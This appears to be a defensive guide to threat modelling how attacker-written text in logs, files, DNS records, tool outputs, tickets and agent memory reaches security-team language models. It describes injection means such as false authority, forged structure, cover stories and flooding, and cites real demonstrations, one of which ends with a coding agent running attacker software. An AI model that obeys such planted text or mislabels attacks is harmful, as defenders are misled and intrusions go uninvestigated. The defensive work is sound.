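# Threat modelling the inputs of language models that analyse hostile material for security teams

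## Why does a language model in a security team need its own threat model?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks, investigates alerts and responds to them. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, a guide from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines the role as limiting the damage from attacks that have got past the organisation's defences. David S's *To SOC or not to SOC?* lists the usual members: analysts who examine events and alerts, engineers who look after the tools, some management, and sometimes specialists in threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods.

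The team works mainly from logs. Servers, firewalls and cloud services record events such as logins and web page requests. Endpoint sensors, which vendors sell as endpoint detection and response (EDR), run on individual computers and record which programs started, what files they touched and where they connected. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers these records in one searchable place. According to the Australian government's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a well-configured SIEM also compares the records with a set of rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when it finds an anomaly. A companion product, SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), can then run a prepared playbook that quarantines a computer, blocks traffic or revokes a credential.

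Each alert needs triage, a quick first judgement of whether it is malicious and how urgent it is. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated.

This is why language models appeal to security teams. A model can label an alert, explain what a suspicious program does, judge an email that an employee has reported as phishing, summarise an incident for the next shift, or recommend a response. An analyser is the model together with the software around it. An agent is an analyser that can also call tools, for instance to run a query or isolate a computer.

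SANS (2026), a security training institute, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, while 36% have built them into a defined workflow. The question covered all kinds of machine learning, so the share using language models is probably lower. Agents are less common. A survey by the intelligence firm Flashpoint found that 25% of security teams actively use them, for jobs ranging from prioritising alerts to blocking IP addresses (Palmer, 2026, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*). The figure was higher in a survey by Dropzone AI, a vendor in this market, where 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*).

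### How the attacker's words reach the model

A language model takes a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) as input and predicts what comes next. The surrounding software assembles a new sequence, called the prompt, for each task. For alert triage, the operator writes standing instructions such as "you are a security analyst; label each event benign, suspicious or malicious". When an alert fires, the software queries the SIEM for related records, turns each one into text, often a list of field names and values, and joins that text to the instructions. The model's continuation of the combined text is the verdict.

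Some of those values come from outsiders. A web server's log records the address a visitor requested and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor can choose both. Whoever attempts a login also chooses the username recorded when it fails. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) conclude in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that once such fields appear in a prompt, the attacker controls part of the prompt.

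Mixing instructions with untrusted text has caused trouble in software before. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a poorly written application runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the visitor's text to the database in a separate slot that is never executed. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such slot. Developers can put markers around the untrusted text and train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but he says the underlying mechanism still only predicts the next token, without separating instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program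 that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

Microsoft also treats the risk as inherent, but it distinguishes preventing an injection from limiting the harm it can do. A team may be unable to guarantee that no injected instruction ever sways the model, yet still be able to guarantee that a swayed model cannot take a particular harmful action, because ordinary software blocks that action.

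Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user and types the manipulative text into the conversation. In a SOC, this would require a dishonest employee or an intruder with an analyst's stolen account. Indirect prompt injection requires no such access. The attacker plants instructions in material that someone else will give the model, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate. Microsoft points out that the text needs no special file format. It can be in an email, a shared document or the data that a tool returns.

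### Four questions and a diagram

Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how somebody could abuse a system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines it as analysing representations of a system "to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Most modern versions follow four questions that Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, sets out:

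1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

People often change the first question to "what are we building?", and Shostack objects because this suggests that the team must analyse the entire system, including parts it finished long ago. The objection has some merit in a SOC. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 38% of respondents use vendors' AI products without customising them. Those teams built nothing, but they decide which logs the product receives and what happens to its verdicts, and those decisions are what they are working on.

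The third question has answers besides a technical fix. A team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping the feature, accept it, or transfer it to somebody else. The Manifesto's fourth question is whether the team did a "good enough" job. That wording suits beginners, but Shostack worries that it draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

Teams usually answer the first question by drawing a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's parts, the data that moves between them and the trust boundaries it crosses. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, such as the line between the public internet and a private network. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends labelling each arrow in the diagram with the type of data and the protocol that carries it, and treating data that crosses a boundary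 as potentially untrusted.

Suppose an analyser reviews failed logins on a company's public portal. A visitor types a username and password, the portal logs the attempt, and the SIEM stores the record. The analyser reads the record and attaches a label and a short reason to the alert, and a human analyst works through the alerts. The first trust boundary, between the visitor and the portal, is easy to spot. The second is between the SIEM and the analyser's prompt, and a diagram drawn before the analyser was added would not show it.

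There is a good reason for that omission. SOCs protect their logs carefully because intruders try to alter or delete them, and a stored log is trustworthy in the sense that it accurately records what happened. But an accurate record includes any text the attacker wrote, and the better the SIEM preserves that text, the more exactly the model receives it. When only database software and people handled the username field, odd text in it was a curiosity. When a language model reads the field, the same text can change the verdict. Microsoft makes the point more generally in an account of its own development process, saying that conventional software works within clear trust boundaries, that AI systems collapse them, and that traditional threat models do not account for prompt injection.

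To answer the second question, "what can go wrong?", many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Shostack, then at Microsoft, paired each kind with the security property it violates. The team considers all six at every element of the diagram. For the login analyser, that might produce the following.

| Threat | Meaning | Property it violates | Example in the login analyser |
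|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A visitor fills the username field with text that poses as a note from a SOC administrator |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Integrity | An intruder edits stored login records before the analyser reads them |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | Non-repudiation | Someone closes an alert, and no record shows whether it was a person or the analyser |
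| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Confidentiality | An employee types a password into the username box by mistake, and the analyser copies it into a widely shared summary |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unavailable | Availability | A visitor submits so much text that the model runs out of room for the rest of the evidence |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorisation | Authorisation | A stranger's text leads the analyser to dismiss an alert, which only SOC staff may do |

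Microsoft recommends the checklist for novices and warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. It fits the login example badly if the visitor impersonates nobody and gives no orders, but types something that makes a run of failed logins look like a routine test. The verdict is then wrong, even though the stored record is intact and the visitor has gained no new permission. A team that went through the six categories mechanically could easily miss this. Several groups have since adapted STRIDE to AI systems.

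### Why filtering does not settle it

All of this more or less applies to any product that shows outside text to a language model. The security analyser differs in how it gets that text.

An office assistant summarises web pages and emails for an employee. Most of this text comes from colleagues, customers and ordinary publishers, and hostile text appears only occasionally, so a filter is suitable. When Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, flags a prompt, the application must block it or take some other defensive action, and blocking usually means the employee misses one summary.

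A security analyser receives hostile text on purpose. The SOC forwards a record because a rule flagged it, or an email because an employee thought it was fraudulent. If the software withheld everything suspicious, the model would have nothing to analyse, and an attacker could hide an intrusion by adding a phrase that triggers the filter. Pandey and Bhujang describe security logs as "adversarial by construction" and note that delivering the text takes the attacker no extra effort, since the defender logs the traffic anyway. One web request can carry both the attack and the text meant to excuse it.

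A more selective filter could remove only the words that look like instructions to a model. This is reasonable to try on some log fields, but it works poorly on phishing emails, which very often consist of instructions such as "pay this invoice today", "open the attachment" and "do not tell anyone". With those removed, the rest of the email may look harmless. David C doubts more generally that blocking known phrases works, because an attacker can reword them without limit. The filter would also miss a harmless-sounding explanation for suspicious evidence, which contains no instructions.

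Detectors are still useful in a SOC as alarms. Ordinary visitors have little reason to address an AI analyst from a username box, so text that does so is good evidence of hostility. The sensible response is to raise the alert's priority and keep the text for a person to read.

What counts as harm is also different for an analyser. Microsoft observes that the purpose of putting text into a model's input is to influence the output, and that the influence becomes a security problem when it leads to something like stolen data or an action the user did not intend. An analyser's output is itself a security decision. Pandey and Bhujang assume a model with no tools, and point out that a false label or a softened summary can still delay containment or mislead the analyst who relies on it.

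### Why before deployment

Shostack compares threat modelling to measuring twice and cutting once. When a team changes an interface, file format or log message late, other software that depends on it has to change too, and problems found late leave fewer options and cause more arguments over priority. Microsoft likewise calls security work at the design stage much cheaper and less risky than adding it afterwards. Neither gives a figure for the saving, so this is experienced practitioners' judgement rather than a measurement, but it is plausible for an analyser. Before launch, the team has to decide whether the analyser's account may only read from the SIEM or also close alerts, which fields go into the prompt, and whether a "benign" label removes an alert from the queue or only moves it down. At that stage, each decision is just a setting. A year later, playbooks depend on the labels, the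 team has planned its shifts around a shorter queue, and removing a permission means finding people to do the work the analyser had taken over.

Permissions deserve the most attention, because the safest rule about them conflicts with what many SOCs want to buy. David C relays a principle from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that analyses hostile material would then have an attacker's privileges, which are almost none, so it could not block an address or quarantine a laptop on its own authority. A team may have good reason to depart from that rule for speed, but it should do so knowingly and while it can still choose otherwise.

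Many teams can still write a threat model before they fully adopt AI agents. In the Flashpoint survey, 20% were running closed pilots of agents and another 35% were considering adoption within the next 12 to 24 months. The task is harder for the 43% of respondents in the SANS survey who already use AI tools outside any defined workflow. An analyst who pastes log entries into a chat window creates a data flow that is missing from the team's diagrams, so these teams will have to begin by finding out what their staff already give to a model.

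## How does a team find every channel through which an attacker's text reaches the model?

A data-flow diagram of the login analyser has one arrow from the SIEM to the prompt. That arrow may carry a dozen values, some set by the portal's software and some typed by a stranger. A channel is any route by which text or other content reaches the model, so the arrow represents several channels. The team needs an inventory with one row per field to see them separately.

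A team can look for these channels with two searches. The first starts from the prompt and traces each piece back to whoever could have written it. The second starts from what an outsider can do and follows it forward to the prompt. The searches overlap a good deal, but each finds channels that the other tends to miss.

### Working backwards from the prompt

The team first captures complete prompts from real runs, exactly as the software sends them to the model. Design documents are a poor substitute because they may not show everything a prompt contains. For example, a template may have a slot named "alert details" that the running system fills with the alert, five related events and a note from an earlier case. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to model the system "as it truly operates". It calls prompt assembly a "first-class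 security boundary" because assumptions about trust build up unnoticed as software retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses text.

The team should capture at least one prompt for each kind of alert, because different kinds pull in different records. For agents, it should keep every prompt from a run, because the software adds the result of each tool call to the prompt before calling the model again.

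The team divides each prompt into its pieces: the standing instructions, the field names, the value of each field, retrieved documents, tool results and any earlier conversation. They trace each piece back through the template, the SIEM query and the log parser until they reach a person or program that could have chosen the words. The standing instructions usually trace back to a colleague with access to the code, while anyone on the internet could have chosen the browser name in a web request.

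The team has to trace the source of each field separately. If it records the whole SIEM in one row as "SIEM, internal, trusted", it will treat the browser name, which an attacker can set, the same way as the time from the server's clock.

### Who recorded it, and who chose the words

Windows writes an entry in its security log whenever a login fails. The time comes from the computer's own clock, but the person connecting supplies the account name and domain. In a demonstration, the security company LevelBlue typed instructions for a model into both of those fields, and the resulting entry had a genuine time next to a made-up account name.

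Windows recorded the attempt accurately, but an outsider chose the text it recorded. The inventory therefore needs one column for what records each field and another for who controls its contents.

Attackers have partial control over some fields. They can influence the source address by choosing which computer to connect from, but they cannot write a sentence there. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) marks such values differently from those an attacker controls completely. Under the older NTLM login protocol, the connecting computer supplies the workstation name in a failed Windows login, although the name looks like something Windows established itself. The entries "fixed by the recorder", "chosen from a limited set" and "free text" describe these cases better than "trusted" and "untrusted".

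Cloud logs are also "partly adversary authored", as Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) write in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, because providers copy in the file names and browser names that a client sends. The paper recommends separating provider-derived fields from client-supplied ones before anything reaches the model, and grouping events into sessions by the provider-derived fields alone. Its prototype groups events this way but does not yet isolate the client's text from the model.

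Separating attacker text from provider-generated text takes care, because a single value can contain both. Someone who takes on a temporary role in Amazon's cloud can choose a session name of up to 64 characters, which Amazon includes in the identity it logs. A team that marked the whole identity field "provider-derived" would miss the text that person chose. For malware analysis, *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) likewise proposes a provenance record that lists the channel separately from the content's origin.

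### Working forwards from the outside

In the second search, the team lists everything a person without an account can do that leaves a trace, such as requesting a page, failing a login, emailing the abuse-reporting address or filling in a support form. The team then follows each trace to see whether it reaches the prompt.

Pasquini and colleagues automated this search for agents that diagnose faults in IT systems, which read much the same logs as a SOC. Their simulated attacker knew nothing about the target's internals. A program crawled the public interface and put test text into every part of a request that it could safely alter. It favoured requests that would fail, because well-designed applications log errors with enough context for an engineer to investigate, and that context often includes what the user sent. On a demonstration social network, 120 requests left the test text in 29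 records.

Blocked traffic also belongs on the list of channels. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how researchers at the startup Tenet planted text through web requests that Cloudflare's firewall refused. The firewall logged the browser name of each request it blocked, and an AI agent later read the log, so the text reached the agent despite the block.

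Tenet also found channels that bypass the company's servers. Many websites publish keys that let visitors' browsers send error reports to a monitoring service, and anyone who copies such a key can submit a fake one. It found more than 2,700 exposed tokens for one service, Datadog, and nearly 2,400 keys for another, Sentry. A team working backwards from its prompt would find the error message and probably attribute it to its own application. Starting from the public key makes it obvious that a stranger could have written the message.

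The team then repeats the exercise for people with more access: a customer with an account, a supplier with a shared folder, and an intruder on one employee's laptop. A SOC cannot skip the intruder, since much of its work begins after a break-in. The intruder chooses the file names and commands that the endpoint sensor records.

### The columns of the inventory

Each row needs eight entries.

| Column | What to write | Example |
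|---|---|---|
| Field | The exact value that enters the prompt | The browser name in a web request, on a separate row from the source address |
| Who records it | The software that writes it down | The company's web server |
| Who controls its contents | Whoever can choose the words, and how freely | Any visitor, as free text |
| Access the attacker needs | The least access that is enough | None for a web request; an account with editing rights for a directory entry |
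| Length and characters that survive | What remains when the value reaches the prompt | A DNS name has at most 253 characters and normally no spaces |
| Transformations on the way | Every step that decodes, cuts, translates or summarises it | The SIEM turns an encoded web address back into readable text |
| Model task that reads it | Labelling, summarising, recommending or choosing a tool | Summarising an incident for the next shift |
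| Where the output goes | Every person, program and store that receives the result | A ticket that another model can search |

The access column records the least access an attacker needs to write to a field, so a field that both a stranger and an administrator can write to is recorded as open to strangers. The column also helps the team decide where to look first. Pandey and Bhujang count six fields as open to an attacker with no credentials: the browser name, the web address, the body of a request, the DNS query, the attempted username and the raw message.

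A team should measure how much of each input the parser keeps and how it changes the text, since the limit in the product's manual may differ. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and warn that truncation and normalisation in real logs could help or hinder an attack. In one of the three applications that Pasquini and colleagues tested, an attacker could control only the URLs in request traces, and their encoding garbled the attacker's text. Attacks on that application failed more often than on the other two, but most still worked. A team should therefore record garbling as an obstacle but keep the channel on its list.

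A short limit on a field offers less protection when a prompt contains many records. If the software places twenty login records in one prompt, the attacker may control all twenty usernames, so the relevant length is their total. The row should give the number of records per prompt as well as the size of the field.

The table has a task column because the same text can affect different tasks differently. Pandey and Bhujang found summaries much easier to sway than labels (see the section on logs). A field used for both summarising and labelling therefore needs an entry for each task.

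Many fields share a recorder, a controller and a path, so the team can group them after checking that they match, instead of filling in all eight columns for each one. It should keep exceptions in separate rows, such as a browser name that passes through an extra decoder in one product but not in others.

### Channels that teams miss

The obvious rows in the inventory come from logs and emails. Others are harder to notice because the text arrives through something that belongs to the SOC. Mr-Akuma (2026) lists many questions about such routes in *LLM Attack Vector Checklist for Threat Modeling*, and describes the list as "a coverage map, not a completeness score". It is one person's compilation and has no data on how often each problem occurs, but it is useful to read after the first draft of the inventory.

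A team can start with enrichment. Before an analyser sees an alert, software often looks up the domain, address or account involved and adds what it finds. The SOC runs the lookup, but the domain's owner writes its DNS records and supplies its registration details. ManageEngine's *AI prompt injection attacks* describes an exercise in which testers put text in the DNS records of a domain they were using to control compromised machines, and the SOC's AI assistant at first called the traffic benign. ManageEngine sells a SIEM and gives no client name or supporting evidence, so the story illustrates the channel but doesn't establish how well it works. Lookups inside the company need the same scrutiny, because an intruder with the right permission can edit text fields such as the description on an employee's account.

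Tool outputs reach an agent's prompt in much the same way, and so do tools' error messages. A database error may repeat the query that caused it, and a file parser's error may include the part of the file it could not read. Developers who mark a tool's normal results as untrusted can forget to mark its errors, which often come through different code.

A single ticket can contain text from several people. A customer writes the complaint, an employee adds a comment and an analyst pastes in a suspicious line from a log. The ticketing system lists the analyst as the author of that last note, although the attacker wrote the pasted line. Zenity Labs planted instructions in Salesforce customer records through public features that turn emails into support cases. As a precaution against injection, Salesforce's assistant did not read its tools' responses, but it followed the planted text when an employee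 later asked a related question. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* maps this route to a MITRE ATLAS entry for prompts that arrive through public-facing applications. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Many analysers also search a library of past cases and runbooks, which are written procedures for handling incidents. They add the passages most similar to the current alert to the prompt. For runbooks, the inventory has to record who can edit the library. Intrinsec's list of possible routes includes phished accounts, insiders and outside collaborators. Past cases carry a different risk because they quote evidence from earlier attacks. Hostile text from a login attack in March could re-enter the prompt in June if a similar attack makes that case the closest match.

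An agent writes its own long-term memory and later reads from it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated in *When AI Remembers Too Much* that an attacker could use indirect prompt injection to put instructions into the memory of an agent built on Amazon's Bedrock service. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reports that Tenet's attack could also leave backdoors in an agent's memory and configuration. A memory entry therefore needs a row that names the source of its contents, even if only the agent can write to the memory.

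Files can carry text outside their main contents. Software that withholds an attachment's body from the model as a precaution may still include its name, title, author and comments. Microsoft points out that images and audio can influence a model just as text does. An employee who reports a phishing email may attach a screenshot, and either a text-recognition program extracts the words or the model reads the picture directly. In the second case, searching the text of captured prompts will not reveal the words, so the inventory needs a row for the image itself.

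### Second-order channels

An attacker's text can reach a model indirectly, through another model's output. The first model reads hostile text and writes a summary, which the software passes to a second model as a trusted finding. The second model may never receive the original text or any warning about where it came from.

Tenet demonstrated this with Sentry, which collects error reports and has its own AI agent, Seer. The researchers submitted a false error that contained a recommended fix. When a coding agent asked Sentry about the error, Seer analysed it and returned the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. According to SC Media, the coding agent trusted the conclusion and ran the attacker's software. The attack didn't require an unusual mistake by Sentry or the coding agent's operator. Each product worked roughly as its designers intended, but information about the hostile text's source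 was lost as the text passed between them.

Attacker text can sometimes reach a model through a connection between agents that the team didn't know existed. AppOmni, which sells security tools for cloud software, found second-order injection in ServiceNow's Now Assist, where agents can discover and call on one another. The attack worked even with protective features switched on, and a default setting that grouped agents into teams contributed to it. A team taking an inventory should read the configuration to see which agents can exchange text, since its diagrams may not show those connections.

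In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025) advises teams to trust a model in such a chain only as far as the least trusted input it receives. Brauchler, who leads AI security work at the consultancy NCC Group, recommends a matrix with the sources of a model's input along one side and the destinations of its output along the other. The analyst then looks for attackers who can write to a source that leads to a destination they want to reach.

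The team can fill in the matrix using the inventory. When one row's output goes into a store that another row reads from, the team copies the first row's controller into the second, and repeats this until a pass changes nothing. For example, suppose a visitor's username enters the login analyser's summary, the summary goes into a ticket, and a third program copies closed tickets into the library of past cases. After a few passes, the visitor is listed as a possible author of text in the prompt of every model that searches the library.

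A SOC that applies the rule strictly will have to count an attacker as a possible author of nearly all the free text its models produce. That is uncomfortable but probably accurate. Brauchler's method still lets numbers and choices from a fixed list pass between models more freely than prose, because a label such as "benign" cannot contain an instruction. The label can be wrong, though, and a second model that relies on it will repeat the error.

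### Checking the inventory with marker strings

Both searches depend on people understanding their own system, and they will have missed something. As an independent check, the team can send a harmless, unique marker string, such as a random run of letters and digits, through each entry point and look for every place it appears.

Pasquini and colleagues built such a test into a defence for fault-diagnosing agents. A crawler first lists the application's public entry points, and the defenders add any they know it missed. The program then sends the marker through every entry point and searches all the logs, metrics and request traces for it, including variants with different capitals or in base64, a common encoding. Outsiders can put text in any part of a record where the marker appears. In one log line from the demonstration social network, the marker appeared as the username, while the time,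 the error code and the type of error came from the system. The defence then builds a template for each kind of affected record, so that software can find the outsider's text in future records. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates, which suggests that exposure can vary widely even between small systems.

A SOC has to follow the marker past the log store. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* describes the next stage in a real company's pipeline, which is to list the attacker-controlled fields that survive entry into a working SIEM, then test whether text in each field reaches and steers the agents that read from the SIEM. A field belongs in the inventory if its text reaches the prompt. Testing whether that text changes the model's answer is a separate step that uses different strings.

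In practice, the check might go as follows.

1. Give every field its own marker, so that a string found in a prompt identifies the field it came from.
2. Send the markers through the real pipeline, using requests, failed logins, emails and files like those the SOC normally receives. Put some in the DNS records of a domain the team owns, and in the name, metadata and image text of a test file.
3. Trigger the analyser on the resulting records and search the captured prompts, then the outputs, tickets, case library and agent memory.
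4. Send longer markers made of numbered blocks to see where each field is cut off, and others with spaces, punctuation, line breaks and non-Latin letters to see which characters survive.
5. Compare every place where a marker emerged with the inventory, and trace any unexpected one back to its source.

Second-order channels, such as summaries and memory, need a different marker. A model summarising an incident will probably drop a meaningless string, so its absence from the next prompt would prove little. An invented computer name or reference number is more likely to survive, because a competent summary would mention it. Testing memory may also take days, since the text may not reappear until a later session.

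The team should tell the analysts on duty about the test, or they may waste time investigating it. It should also keep test files away from outside scanning services that share submissions. After the test, it should remove the markers from case libraries and memories.

A marker that appears proves that a channel exists, but a missing marker is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the record may have fallen outside the analyser's search or the software may have changed the string beyond recognition. Pasquini and colleagues say that the completeness of their list depends on how thoroughly the defenders cover the entry points. They argue that defenders have the advantage here, because they can read the source code and attackers usually cannot. This argument holds for an application a company wrote itself, but it is weaker for a SOC, whose SIEM collects records from dozens of bought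 products, and weaker still where a vendor hides its analyser's prompts. In that case, the team can ask the vendor which fields enter the prompt and search for markers in the product's output.

The test also covers only the text that users and outsiders send in. Pasquini and colleagues note that their setup would not catch a malicious tool installed for the agent, so tools need their own rows and their own review. The team should repeat the test whenever it adds a log source, connects a new tool, changes how the software assembles the prompt or updates a parser, because a new parser version can keep characters that the old one removed.

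## What can an attacker try to achieve through each channel?

After completing the inventory of who can write to each field and which model reads it, a team has to work out what those people would want from the model. It helps to separate an attacker's goals from the means of achieving them. A goal is the result the attacker wants, such as an intrusion that nobody investigates, and a means is the kind of text that brings it about, such as a fake note from an administrator.

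An attacker can use one method for several goals. The same fake note could ask a model to dismiss an alert or to unlock an account. An attacker who only wants the alert dismissed could instead invent a harmless reason for the activity. A team that doesn't separate methods from goals tends to write "prompt injection" in every row of its threat register (the table that lists each threat with its impact, control and owner), and so doesn't record what the SOC would lose.

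*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists seven attacker goals separately from the routes into the agent. One goal, "integrity subversion", covers every kind of incorrect or policy-breaking output. This is too broad for a SOC because missing an intrusion and searching the wrong computer do different damage, so the list below splits it. The list also omits supply-chain compromise, which targets the model and its components rather than the material it analyses.

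### Six goals

- **Hide an attack.** The model calls malicious activity harmless or leaves it out. Example: a run of failed logins gets the label "benign".
- **Misdirect the investigation.** The model notices the attack but gets its cause, author or extent wrong. Example: planted strings in a malware file lead the model to name the wrong criminal group.
- **Deny analysis.** The model refuses, stops early or runs out of room before it reaches the malicious content. Example: the model declines to describe a file, and the file waits for a person.
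- **Trigger a harmful action.** An agent uses its tools against the organisation. Example: it isolates a healthy payment server.
- **Leak confidential data.** Private material leaves through the model's output or tools. Example: an agent opens a web address that contains part of an incident report.
- **Plant false information.** A false statement enters a store that later cases draw on. Example: a closed case describes an attacker's domain as a partner's.

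Planting false information does no damage until a model or an analyst reuses that information. Dehghantanha calls such goals "enablers" because they give the attacker more leverage for a later step. A test that checks only the current verdict will miss them.

### Six means, and attacks on the surrounding software

A direct command tells the model what to do, for example to rate an event as low severity. False authority makes a command or claim seem to come from an administrator, a policy or the system itself.

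Forged structure imitates the markers that the software uses to separate data from instructions. The model may then read the rest of a log field as a new instruction, or as a separate record from a trusted source. MITRE ATLAS (2026) describes a version that targets searchable libraries, in which an attacker hides a fake document inside a genuine entry and the model mistakes it for a separate search result. Defenders cannot delete the fake document directly because it has no entry of its own in the library.

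A cover story offers an innocent explanation for suspicious evidence, such as a scheduled security test, without giving the model instructions. A refusal trigger is material that the model's safety training leads it to decline, placed where the model must read it to do its job. Flooding fills the prompt with harmless or repetitive text until little room remains for the evidence. Truncation exploits software that cuts off everything after a length limit. The attacker puts padding ahead of the malicious part to push it past that limit.

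Attackers can also disguise any of these. Besides the metadata and images in the inventory, CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) lists email footers as a hiding place. MITRE ATLAS adds tiny or background-coloured text and encodings such as base64. The model may therefore read text that the analyst checking its work never sees.

Some attacks don't need to influence the model. A parser unpacks a file before the model reads it, and a bug in the parser could let the file crash the analyser or run code on its server. SOCs faced this problem long before they used language models, but a new analyser often adds new parsers.

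An attacker can also target the display that shows the model's answer. If a summary contains a link to an image, the analyst's browser may load the image automatically and send any data in the link to the attacker's server. Control codes can change what a text terminal shows. The model may pass on such links or codes by accurately copying a hostile log line into its summary, even if it follows no instructions from the attacker.

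### Which pairs to model first

Seven channels and six goals make 42 pairs, more than most teams can model in detail before launch. The marks below give a suggested order for modelling them. They are based on an assumed setup with an analyser that labels and summarises, and an agent that can run searches and open web pages but needs a person's approval to change anything.

| Channel | Hide an attack | Misdirect | Deny analysis | Harmful action | Leak data | Plant false information |
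|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | First | First | Next | Next | Later | Next |
| Files | First | Next | First | Next | Later | Next |
| Emails | First | Next | Later | Next | Next | Later |
| Web pages | First | Next | Next | Next | First | Next |
| Outside reports | Next | First | Later | Next | Later | First |
| Tool outputs | Next | Next | Later | First | First | Next |
| Stored notes | First | Next | Later | Next | Next | Next |

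The marks are judgements about who can write to a channel and what the model does with its content. Measured success rates should override them, and later sections give these rates for logs and files.

Hiding an attack through logs ranks first because a stranger can write to many log fields with one web request, and the model's job is to label the resulting entries. The attacker can often choose when the model runs too, because in automated triage, triggering a detection rule also starts the model. Leaking data through logs ranks lower because the attacker still needs a way to receive the data.

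Files have a "First" under denial of analysis because the attacker writes the whole file and can add far more padding than would fit in a username. Web pages have a "First" under leaks because opening a page sends a request to its owner's server. If hostile text gets the agent to add private data to the address, the attacker can read that data in the server's log.

An attacker usually has to work harder to get a false claim into an outside report, since someone has to publish it where the SOC will find it. But the SOC reuses the reports it collects, so a model that extracts a list of malicious addresses from them can carry one false entry into many later cases.

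Only agents have tool outputs, so any model that reads this channel can also call tools. The team should distinguish two causes of a hostile output, as MITRE ATLAS does. A legitimate tool may fetch data that an attacker has poisoned, or the tool itself may be malicious. Marking the output as untrusted helps in both cases, but it does not stop a malicious tool's own code from doing damage.

Few outsiders can write directly to stored notes, but text from the other channels ends up there. A note that calls a domain safe could hide a later attack. MITRE ATLAS also lists self-replicating prompts, which cause a model to repeat them in its output. One bad note could therefore produce others, so deleting the original may not be enough.

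The order of priority depends on the system's permissions. If an agent can isolate computers or close alerts without approval, every "Next" under harmful action becomes "First". If an analyser has no tools and its console shows only plain text, leaks are less urgent, unless its summaries go to people outside the SOC.

### What counts as success

An attacker can benefit from text that lowers a verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious", even if it doesn't reach "benign". Suppose analysts open malicious alerts within 15 minutes and suspicious ones by the end of an eight-hour shift. The lower verdict could give an intruder most of a working day. If the team never reaches the end of its queue, it may never open the case.

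The label may also be right while the rest of the answer is wrong. A summary that correctly reports an intrusion but omits one of two infected computers can lead the team to clean only one and close the case.

Tests should therefore compare the whole answer with and without the hostile text. Because a model's answers vary, the team should run both versions several times and record any lower labels, missing facts and changed recommendations. An attack success rate that counts only complete reversals would miss these smaller changes.

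Putting "ignore previous instructions" in a field and seeing whether the model obeys tests only one wording of a direct command, and attackers have many other techniques. In its entry on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules, MITRE ATLAS gives the phrase as an example of one of nine common strategies. CrowdStrike, which sells a detector, tracks more than 150 injection techniques, though that figure depends on how finely the company divides them.

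The phrase is also well known, and developers keep training their models against known attacks, so a model that resists it may still follow a less familiar command. Three of the six means (the cover story, the refusal trigger, and flooding or truncation) need no instruction, so resistance to the phrase is weak evidence that a model will resist them.

For each pair marked "First", a better starting set includes one test of every means the channel can carry. Field lengths rule some out. For example, a 64-character session name can hold a short command or cover story but cannot flood a prompt on its own.

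### Standard names

Two public lists provide names that others will recognise: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a community ranking of the risks in applications built on language models. The table gives the nearest match in each list, using version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data and the OWASP list of 3 August 2026. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means adding passages from a searchable library to the prompt.

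| Goal or means | Nearest ATLAS technique | Nearest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an attack | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | LLM07 Misinformation |
| Misdirect the investigation | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | LLM07 Misinformation |
| Deny analysis | Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |
| Trigger a harmful action | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | LLM03 Excessive Agency |
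| Leak confidential data | LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057); Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure |
| Plant false information | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070); AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
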